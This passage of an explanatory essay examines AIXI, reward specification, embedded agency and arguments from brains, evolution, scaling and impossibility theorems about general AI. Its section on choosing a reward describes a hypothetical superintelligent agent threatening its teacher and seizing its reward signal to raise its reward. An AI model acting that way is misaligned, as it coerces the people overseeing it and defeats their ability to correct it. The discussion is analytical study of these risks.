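AIXI may still be a useful first step even if it doesn't show that general AI lacks only computing power. In 2015 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we should first ask how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, because if we can't answer that, we don't yet understand what we are trying to do.

His main example is chess. In the 1830s the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could do what the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton, appeared to do, which was play chess very well. He reasoned that gears can carry out algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position allows many moves and nothing determines the opponent's reply. Poe concluded that a person was hiding inside the Turk. He was right about that, but a machine can play chess by going through the possible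 moves and replies one by one.

Shannon described that procedure in 1950. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, which took new ideas as well as faster hardware, notably better ways to prune the search and evaluate positions. Yudkowsky argues that Shannon had a hard problem, whereas Poe was confused about what the problem was. He thinks Solomonoff did for learning in 1964 what Shannon had done for chess, but he does not say that the rest is only a matter of efficiency.

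A reader objected that Shannon's method was finite. Yudkowsky calls a machine that can immediately run any finite computation a "hypercomputer". Such a machine would play perfect chess but could not calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Shannon also proposed a shallow search with rough scores for positions, which would run on hardware that people could build at the time. Even a mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed could in principle have looked a move or two ahead and beaten some beginners, which would have been enough to refute Poe. Someone who doubts that machines can learn about the world in general could reply to Solomonoff that no possible technology can run his method, but Poe could not have said this of Shannon's.

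The reader suggested a ladder from complete ignorance to a practical program:

- We have no idea how to solve the problem.
- We could solve it with infinitely many steps.
- We could solve it with a finite but unimaginably large number of steps.
- We could solve it if we turned the whole universe into a computer.
- We could solve it with several orders of magnitude more computing power than we have.
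- We can solve it with realistic resources.

Each of these advances might take about as much new understanding as any other. Solomonoff's theory provided a method for general learning where none had been known, but the method needs infinitely many steps. Time-limited versions of AIXI, such as AIXItl, need only finitely many, though still far more than the universe could supply for strategies of any useful length.

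The objection defeats the comparison with Shannon, but not the more modest claim that a precise definition reduces confusion. How much confusion it removes depends on the problem. For example, a list can be sorted by trying every order until one is sorted. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, whereas merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 69 comparisons. Someone who knew only the first method would know exactly what a sorted list is, but almost nothing about how to sort one efficiently.

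AIXI resembles both methods. Its search through possible futures is closely related to Shannon's search, and programmers know how to prune it or sample from it. Its sum over all programs is more like trying every order of the list. Veness and colleagues ran a version on ordinary computers that sampled the search but replaced the sum over programs with context trees.

Some theorists accept an unbounded solution only if it is a limit of bounded ones, so that a powerful enough ordinary computer could in principle come as close to it as we like. For example, they let a theory assume a device that finds a proof of any provable statement, because an ordinary program that searches through longer and longer proofs will eventually find one. Solomonoff's predictions also qualify, and so does near-optimal AIXI if it counts every reward before the world ends. The discounted version that counts rewards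 only in worlds that last forever doesn't always qualify.

This criterion excludes some impossible machines, but it doesn't require the bounded programs to get close at any particular speed. Other researchers prefer to start with an agent that has fixed computing power, and increase that power only at the end. Such an agent might assign a probability to a program never stopping, and raise it the longer the program runs. AIXI's definition doesn't describe this reasoning because it treats the exact weights as already calculated.

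### Choosing a reference machine

Even someone with a computer that could complete infinitely many steps and run AIXI would first have to choose a reference machine, because this choice determines which worlds count as simple.

For prediction, the choice of reference machine matters little in the long run. If one machine can simulate another with a seven-bit prefix, switching to it adds at most about seven to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee and construct two kinds of reference machine that make it perform badly.

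One kind of universal machine makes AIXI indifferent to everything it does. Suppose the agent can go left or right in each cycle and has a lifetime of m cycles. The machine uses the first m bits of every program, one per cycle, to decide whether to swap the agent's action. If the bit is 1, the program receives the opposite of the action the agent took. Every possible sequence of m bits has the same weight, so for each world that rewards going left there is an equally likely one that rewards going right. All actions then have the same expected reward for the agent's whole life. This machine is rather unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits, and an agent with a longer lifetime would no longer be indifferent to everything it does.

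The other kind makes AIXI dogmatic. For any computable policy, however poor, we can add a world to the mixture that behaves exactly like the usual mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from the policy, all later rewards are zero. Leike and Hutter give this world a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2.

With ε = 0.01, the special world has about 99% of the total weight. Obeying the policy can't change this share, because the special world and the usual mixture make the same predictions for an agent that obeys. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth at most 0.01/1.01 on average, slightly less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so. For example, if the policy predicted every third bit of a sequence correctly and got the others wrong, AIXI would follow it and score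 1/3, although random guessing would score 1/2.

The dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with a prefix of only about seven bits. This difference would barely affect a predictor, but it can determine everything AIXI does. More computing power wouldn't help, because this AIXI already calculates everything perfectly and still avoids the one experiment that would show that the harm it expects doesn't occur.

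These results weaken the first step of the hardware argument. AIXI has traditionally been called optimal partly because no other agent does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, including doing nothing, because for any policy there is a world that rewards exactly what the policy does at some point and punishes everything else. AIXI also gets the highest score on the intelligence measure, but only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. With a different one, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

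It's reasonable to object that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, but the objection requires an account of which machines are natural, and nobody has a satisfactory one. We could require that the machine and some standard machine each need only a short prefix to imitate the other, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Lattimore's BayesExp approaches the best achievable rewards on average whatever the reference machine, but to do so it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It may also end up in a trap that it can never leave, where it does only as well as any agent could in that trap.

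### Choosing a reward

AIXI maximises the number it receives as reward, but its definition doesn't specify where that number comes from. The defender in 2016 conceded this by asking for some vagueness about goals. Hutter suggests that people could reward a robot for how well it does the tasks they want done, such as looking after a child, but he also says that any superintelligent robot could manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

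Suppose the teacher gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle for good childcare but would give 1 under threat. If AIXI knows this and expects no later punishment, it will threaten the teacher. The mistake is in treating the teacher's reward as a measure of the child's welfare, not in AIXI's calculation. Hutter expects that an agent wouldn't tamper with its own reward system, as people do when they take drugs, because an early death would reduce its long-term reward. But that reason wouldn't apply to an agent that could both secure the reward signal and protect itself.

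Even with unlimited computing power, we wouldn't know how to make the agent work out what people want by watching them. A perfect predictor would predict what a person does, including her mistakes. Suppose a chess player leaves her queen undefended and loses the game. She may have wanted to win and blundered, or she may have wanted to lose and played well. If both explanations predict the same moves, we can't choose between them by predicting better. We need a further assumption about how people's goals relate to their behaviour, and it has to come from outside the predictor.

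### An agent inside its world

AIXI's definition treats the agent and its world as two separate machines that exchange actions and percepts. Nothing that happens in the world can damage the agent's calculation or change its program. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, needs electricity and can break.

Suppose a robot that runs AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. It should predict that its percepts will then stop, but all its data come from cycles in which the computer was working. It could see anvils crush other computers, but AIXI's definition doesn't identify any object in the world as the computer it runs on. Some programs in its mixture stop after the anvil falls, while others go on printing percepts. Which of them have more weight depends on the reference machine and the data so far, and the agent can't learn by testing its prediction.

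A full description of the robot's world would also have to include the robot's own calculation. No program can run AIXI exactly, so no program in AIXI's mixture can simulate a world in which AIXI is running.

Making the agent computable doesn't remove this problem. An agent that runs a huge number of programs for up to t steps each needs far more than t steps itself, so a program that simulated the agent's computer step by step would exceed the time limit. A faster computer would allow a larger t, but the agent's running time would rise with it. The agent could still use rougher models of itself that run within the limit, as people do, but AIXI's theory doesn't specify which rough models to trust.

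## Do the arguments from brains, evolution and scaling avoid the problem?

Many people who expect more computing power to produce general AI never mention AIXI and argue instead from the human brain, the evolution that produced it, or the AI systems that companies have already trained. All of these exist and run on finite resources, so AIXI's uncomputability can't show that they are impossible. AIXI is uncomputable because it has to learn every computable pattern, and people don't meet that standard. If a program could reproduce an engineer's guesses, Putnam's construction would turn that program into a sequence she never learns to predict, but she could still be a good engineer.

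Intractability is a bigger problem for these arguments, because a program that takes little compute to run may still take far too much to find.

### The brain

The argument from the brain has two premises: people are generally intelligent, and a program could reproduce what their brains do closely enough to be intelligent too. If both are true, a generally intelligent program is possible, and the brain's computing power indicates roughly how large a computer that program needs. Some critics reject the second premise and hold that the brain does something uncomputable.

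*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its central estimate of the brain's computation is about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each is active about once a second, so the estimate allows a few operations per activation. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about as many low-precision operations per second, but it has far too little memory to store even one number per synapse.

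This shows only that a suitable program exists, not what it is. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which limits how much of the brain's design people can inherit. But there are 2 to the power of six billion possible genomes of that size, far too many to try one by one. Researchers would have to copy a brain in detail, understand how it works, or search using a method that builds on partial successes. Cotra doubts that they could quickly design anything as compact as a genome. They would need to work out how genes direct the growth of a brain, or invent something equally effective.

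The founders of the field also thought the main difficulty was the missing program. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the problem of making a machine pass for a person in written conversation "mainly one of programming". He would have been surprised if it took more than 10⁹ bits of storage, and 10⁷ bits was already practicable. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working at that rate could finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Together they would write about 1.1 billion digits.

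McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) took a similar view in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. They conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They also noted that a machine can solve any problem with checkable answers by trying every possible answer in order. Ruling out this method as inefficient, they wrote, would require a theory of how complex different calculations are, which hardly existed yet.

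Both papers probably underestimated how much hardware would be needed. Turing argued that parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a margin of safety. But billions of nerve cells work at the same time, while the Manchester computer he used carried out fewer than a thousand instructions per second, one after another. If Cotra's figure is about right, that machine was about a trillion times slower than a brain. A much more efficient program might not need the brain's speed, but nobody knew of one. A faster machine wouldn't have helped much in 1950, because nobody could have written the program for it.

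Turing suggested making the programming easier by writing a program to simulate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

Cotra calculated how much computation such an education would take if machines learned as efficiently as people. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ in total. She doubted that this would be enough, because evolution may have given babies built-in expectations about faces, objects and language, and because the models of 2020 needed much more data than a child gets. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. Cotra also argued that if 10²⁴ operations were enough, some company would already have paid for them. Even assuming that a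 human lifetime was the right comparison, her median estimate was about 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher.

Developers have since gone well past the lifetime figure. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. Six years of that growth would bring them to about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or several hundred lifetimes of brain activity. These systems can do a lot of expert work, but the world economy isn't growing at anywhere near the 30% a year that Cotra associated with transformative AI. With the methods people have used so far, a lifetime's worth of computation has not been enough for transformative AI. The brain's inherited head start, which evolution took a very long time to produce, may explain part of the difference.

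### Evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so perhaps engineers can produce intelligence too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. One is that computers will soon be fast enough to run an evolutionary search as large as the natural one. The other is that a problem evolution could solve can't be extremely hard for engineers, who can also use other methods. Both assume that the evolution of intelligence wasn't a fluke.

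Cotra's report estimates that rerunning evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. (Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.) *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) breaks this estimate into three factors that are multiplied together. About 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons evolved, an average of some 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and a typical animal had a brain like a tiny worm's, which does about 10⁴ operations per second. Human brains barely affect the total because there were so few of them. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all pre-agricultural humans at under 10¹⁸, compared with 10²⁴ in insects.

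This amount of computation is finite and tiny compared with the 10¹²⁰ operations the universe could have performed, but nobody can carry it out today. It is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the 4 × 10²⁶ operations estimated above for the largest training runs. The computing power that chips provide for the same money has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 80 years. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would close it in 24 years, but most of that growth comes from higher spending, which would have to rise more than a billionfold.

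The estimate counts only what happened inside brains. A rerun would also need a world for the animals to live in, and the cost of that depends on how detailed it has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several alternatives and added one of their own:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Cotra's count of brain activity | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, plus a fairly simple simulated environment | still about 10⁴¹ |
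| All the energy Earth received from the Sun, used as efficiently as physics allows | 10⁴⁵ |
| The same energy, used as efficiently as a human brain uses it | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

Engineers could also be much more efficient than evolution. Most natural selection had little to do with intelligence, since it also acted on immune systems and resistance to parasites, and repeatedly removed the same lethal mutations. Turing pointed out that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Shulman and Bostrom think these advantages could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they know of no good way to estimate the reduction. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's total down to 10¹⁶ operations, which a single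 H100 could do in seconds. This uncertainty makes the argument from rerunning evolution hard to use.

### Only the successful searches have observers

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that we could never have observed a failed search. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, it would still evolve somewhere in a large enough universe, and anyone who wondered about its origins would live on one of those planets. Like us, they would see that evolution had succeeded on their planet.

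This could make a rerun intractable. If one run takes 10⁴¹ operations and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of operations needed for a success is 10⁴¹/p. For p = 1/1,000,000 it is 10⁴⁷, which is the largest correction for this effect in Ahuja and Schmidt's survey. For p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ it is 10¹⁰⁴¹, far more than the universe could perform. The search would still be computable, because repeating the run often enough would almost certainly produce an intelligent program.

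How much we can infer about p from our own existence depends on an unresolved philosophical dispute, which can be illustrated with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Shulman and Bostrom ask how likely heads is, given that you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails.
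- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, strongly supports the argument from evolution. There would be many more such observers if intelligence evolves easily, so our existence counts overwhelmingly against the view that it evolved here by a fluke, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to reaching such a strong conclusion with so little regard for that evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are.

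With self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because every observer comes from a planet where it evolved. The evidence has to come from things that didn't need to happen for us to be here, such as the evolution of intelligence in octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. So getting from a worm to a clever animal probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

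But the luck could have come earlier, since all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, or later, since no other lineage we know of has gone from the level of a crow or an elephant to that of a human. Humans may have prevented others from doing so by occupying the niche first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the record rules out many particular ways it could be hard, so they still think it should make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

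### Scaling

Training a neural network is also a search for a program, in which developers adjust billions of numbers step by step to reduce the network's errors. They can observe failed runs as well as successful ones, so this evidence doesn't have the same selection effect. The evidence isn't independent of evolution, though, because language models learn from text that human brains produced.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that search and learning, general methods that can use more computing power, have repeatedly beaten programs that rely on human knowledge of a subject. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton was recommending a kind of method, and somebody still has to find a method that makes good use of the extra power. The essay therefore doesn't support the hardware claim, though people sometimes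 quote it as if it did.

The argument from scaling has three premises. AI systems have become predictably better as developers used more computation, the trend will continue up to general intelligence, and the amount needed will be affordable. The evidence for the trend comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is

error = E + a · C^(−b)

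where C is the amount of computation and E is the error that remains however large C gets. The constants a and b, like E, come from the data. If b is 0.05, for example, halving the part of the error above E takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation, and halving it again takes another factor of a million. Progress of this kind can be perfectly predictable and still become too expensive.

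Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. These laws usually predict a model's average error on data similar to its training data. They aren't enough to predict which abilities a model gains as that error falls, or how well it will handle unfamiliar tasks. When computation grows exponentially, abilities grow at a steady rate if each new one requires ten times as much computation as the last, but exponentially if they increase in proportion to computation. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between.

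The brain is a working general intelligence, but we don't have its program. Developers do have a method in scaling, though its past success doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce every human ability at an affordable price.

### How much of the progress came from hardware?

The growth in computing power is only part of the explanation for recent progress. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly growth factors into what they call effective compute. The table adds what each amounts to over ten years and its share of the total growth. (The shares use logarithms, because the factors multiply.)

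| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware for the same money | 1.5× | 58× | 17% |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5× | 9,500× | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 3× | 59,000× | 45% |

Together they give growth of about 11× a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10×. "Hardware" could mean the first row or the first two, but even the first two account for only about half of the growth.

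All three factors are uncertain, though the first is perhaps the least so. Estimates for algorithms vary especially widely. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6× a year, based on a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that combines the results of many benchmarks. With that figure, algorithms account for 58% of the growth and better hardware for only 13%. By contrast, an early study of image recognition found that the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or only about 1.7× a year.

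Cotra relied mainly on that early study and then assumed even slower progress for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumptions with later data that John Crox compiled from the research group Epoch AI. She was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. This is the main reason she underestimated the growth of effective compute, which she put at 3.6× a year when it was 10.7×. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Astral Codex Ten attributes to this error most of the gap between her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, and the much earlier dates that many people now expect.

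These estimates also share a weakness, because nobody measures algorithmic progress directly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers usually credit algorithms with any improvement that growth in training computation doesn't explain. They also tend to assume that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computation by the same factor in small and large training runs.

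The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains from better algorithms don't depend on scale, though the paper discusses what would change if they did. That assumption seems to be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two major advances helped large training runs much more than small ones. The first replaced LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The second was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. Developers at the frontier gained efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands, while for developers of small models, algorithmic progress was much closer to hardware progress.

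*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets the finding as an increase in the exponent of the scaling law, b in the formula above. Suppose an old algorithm has b = 0.05, a new one has b = 0.06, and the two do equally well with 10¹⁵ operations. If we ignore the error E that no amount of computation removes, the old algorithm needs 10 times as much computation to match the new one at 10²⁰ operations, and 100 times as much to match it at 10²⁵.

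With numbers like these, the shares in the table no longer have a single correct value, because they depend on whether we count the hardware or the algorithm first. Suppose a developer moves from the old algorithm at 10²⁰ operations to the new one at 10²⁵. The old algorithm would need 10²⁷ operations to match the result, so the total gain is a factor of 10⁷. If we count the hardware first, it contributes a factor of 10⁵ and the algorithm 10². If we count the algorithm first, it contributes only a factor of 10 and the hardware 10⁶. Neither order is more correct, and the two values for the hardware's contribution differ by a factor of ten.

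*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves a system only while there is enough computation to use it. In that case, even if AI systems took over AI research and discovered much better algorithms, getting the full benefit would require more computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that limits on computation may also make such algorithms harder to discover, because their advantage is small in small experiments. If so, some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the table also depended on having more hardware.

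## Do these limits show that general AI is impossible?

AIXI is uncomputable, so it may seem that nobody can ever build a general AI. The argument goes like this:

1. AIXI is the ideal general agent.
2. No computer can run AIXI.
3. So no computer can be generally intelligent.

These limits would show that general AI is impossible only if anything generally intelligent had to do what AIXI does. Nobody has proved this, and it is almost certainly false. People are the standard example of general intelligence, and they don't weigh every possible program before they act. Even on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, some ordinary programs score almost as well as AIXI.

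Definitions of intelligence needn't demand perfection either. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI can't do, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI is an odd ideal by that definition because it has unlimited computing power.

A proof that general AI is impossible would have to show either that people do something no program can do, or that a suitable program exists but nobody can feasibly find it.

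### Gödel's theorem and human understanding

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something no program can, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Let F be a program that prints the statements of arithmetic it can prove. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F never prints G". If F is consistent, it never prints G, so G is true. Lucas held that F can't prove such statements but "we can see" that they are true, and concluded that no such machine could be a complete model of a mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas and argues against him.

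Penrose supposes that he is F, meaning that F contains every method of proof that people can follow. He trusts these methods, so he also trusts F′, which is F plus the assumption that he is F. He can therefore see that Gödel's statement for F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, so he can't be F.

The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem only establishes "if F is consistent, then G is true", and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. She may have good reasons to think so if F is a simple system that she understands well. But if F contains everything she would ever accept as proved, she has to know that she is consistent herself, and people contradict themselves without noticing. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A person who was a consistent F would therefore be as unable as the machine to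 prove that F is consistent, or to prove G.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that Penrose's trust in his own methods leads to a contradiction even if he doesn't assume he is a machine. If Chalmers is right, the contradiction doesn't show that Penrose isn't a machine. C. H. Whiteley had answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and this is little evidence that everyone else has a kind of mind he lacks.

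According to *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), Penrose allows that understanding may be a computation of some kind, though not one that a Turing machine could do. He doesn't claim that it is supernatural. If he were right, digital computers couldn't reproduce understanding, but engineers might still build a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

### Two impossibility claims from 2026

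*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks and a probability distribution over them. It proves that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is generally intelligent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

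*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose a program Q is generally intelligent. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and, if P ever stops, then behaves exactly like Q. The new program is generally intelligent if and only if P stops, so a perfect test for general intelligence would solve the halting problem.

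*The Relativity of AGI* rules out a general procedure by which systems could certify their own general intelligence, but it makes no case against progress in AI. Its result concerns testing for general intelligence rather than building it. By the same proof, no program can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers write sorting programs and prove that they work.

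Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and call general AI mathematically impossible. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately, without preparation, to non-ergodic processes. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs.

Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses 10% of her money every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting stake, while a typical player has about half a percent of her stake left.

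Landgrebe and Smith argue that guarantees for machine learning require future data to come from the same distribution as the training data. They say this condition always fails because people and their surroundings keep changing. They conclude that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, so nobody can write a program that implements one.

The argument has a gap, because a machine with no guarantee of success may still succeed. People have no guarantee either when their circumstances change, and they usually cope. A non-ergodic process can also be computable, since a few lines of code can simulate the gamble and calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then their argument rests mostly on complexity, and they would need to show that no useful model of a complex system can be good enough.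 A machine might also respond adequately without being a model of a human brain.

They concede that the brain's behaviour may be computable once someone knows its equations and starting state, but object that nobody could obtain these for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. So they are claiming that nobody could find the program, which is different from claiming that no program exists. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments reduce to this question of what a machine can learn.

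The online essay *The Infinite Choice Barrier* claims that an algorithm can't go beyond its original symbols and rules. But a universal Turing machine that uses only 0 and 1 can write and run the rule table of any other machine, whatever symbols that machine uses. The essay's claim that learning can't converge when outcomes have no finite mean is also too strong. If the probability of an outcome above x is 1/x for every x above 1, the mean is infinite, but the median is 2 and a learner can estimate it from enough data.

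### A theorem about learning from people

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise version of the claim that nobody can find a program that behaves like a person. It accepts that such a program could exist and might even run quickly, but argues that learning it from examples of human behaviour is intractable.

They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples and use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written in n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution D. The engineer has to find a program A of at most K bits for which

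Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must succeed noticeably more often. The learning method itself may fail on most attempts.

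The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each consisting of an n-bit string and one further bit, together with a size limit k. One of two things is true:

- Some fast program of at most k bits always predicts the further bit correctly.
- No program of at most k bits does more than a minute amount better than tossing a coin.

The problem is to find out which. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learner of human-like behaviour would solve it as follows:

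1. Give the learner the examples, treating the strings as situations and the further bits as behaviours, and set K = k.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best result.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, the learner will almost certainly find one that beats chance after enough attempts. For instance, a learner that succeeds one time in ten has only about a 0.5% chance of failing fifty times in a row. If no small program beats chance, the learner can't find one. So the fast learner doesn't exist unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms, which most researchers doubt.

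Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning requires astronomical resources for situations as complex as those people deal with. In ScienceBlog, van Rooij gives the example of a conversation, which may depend on something said fifteen minutes ago, a year ago or half a lifetime ago. At 150 words a minute and ten bits a word, fifteen minutes of talk contains 22,500 bits, and there are about 10⁶⁷⁷³ strings of that length, so no learner could see more than a tiny fraction of them.

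The number of possible inputs doesn't determine how hard a task is to learn. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of hundred-digit numbers, and children learn one short rule for adding any pair. A proof that a problem is NP-hard also doesn't establish a running time for inputs of any particular size.

### Does the theorem apply to human behaviour?

The informal description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that this gap invalidates the impossibility claim. The proof shows that no fast method learns from every such distribution, but not that the distribution of human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

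He points out that the mathematics would stay the same if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to recognise those images is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. Engineers can also build suitable assumptions into a learning method, as they did for the first networks to perform well on ImageNet. No learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems, but engineers only need one that works well on the problems people face.

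The size limit K is another weakness of the proof, because a much longer program might predict the data well even when no program of K bits beats chance. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast learner that is allowed to use much more memory than the shortest good program needs.

Van Rooij and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and van Rooij's public comments treat it as important that D isn't completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample from it. He answers that this restriction still allows countless distributions that have nothing to do with people, such as the outputs of cryptographic functions.

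A defender could say that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour does include these hard cases. Guerzhoy also considers this argument. Learning may be much easier if the data include the written intermediate steps, and the task may be unfair if they don't. For example, if someone encrypts messages by combining them with a secret list of random bits, no program could learn to predict the encrypted text without the list, but other people couldn't predict it either.

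Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers can't get around the theorem by modelling language, reasoning and perception separately. Engineers who could quickly build and combine the parts would have a fast way to build the whole system. This argument is valid if building the whole system is intractable, which is the point in dispute.

### Worst cases and average cases

The theorem is a worst-case result. It means that every fast method fails on at least one problem, not that it fails often or on any given problem. Guerzhoy compares it to the switch puzzles of 3-SAT, which are NP-hard in general. But suppose every rule in a puzzle mentions only two switches. If a rule requires switch 1 or switch 2 to be on, turning off switch 1 forces switch 2 on, which may force the setting of a third, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, switch 1 has to be on. A computer can solve such a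 puzzle almost immediately, even with thousands of switches.

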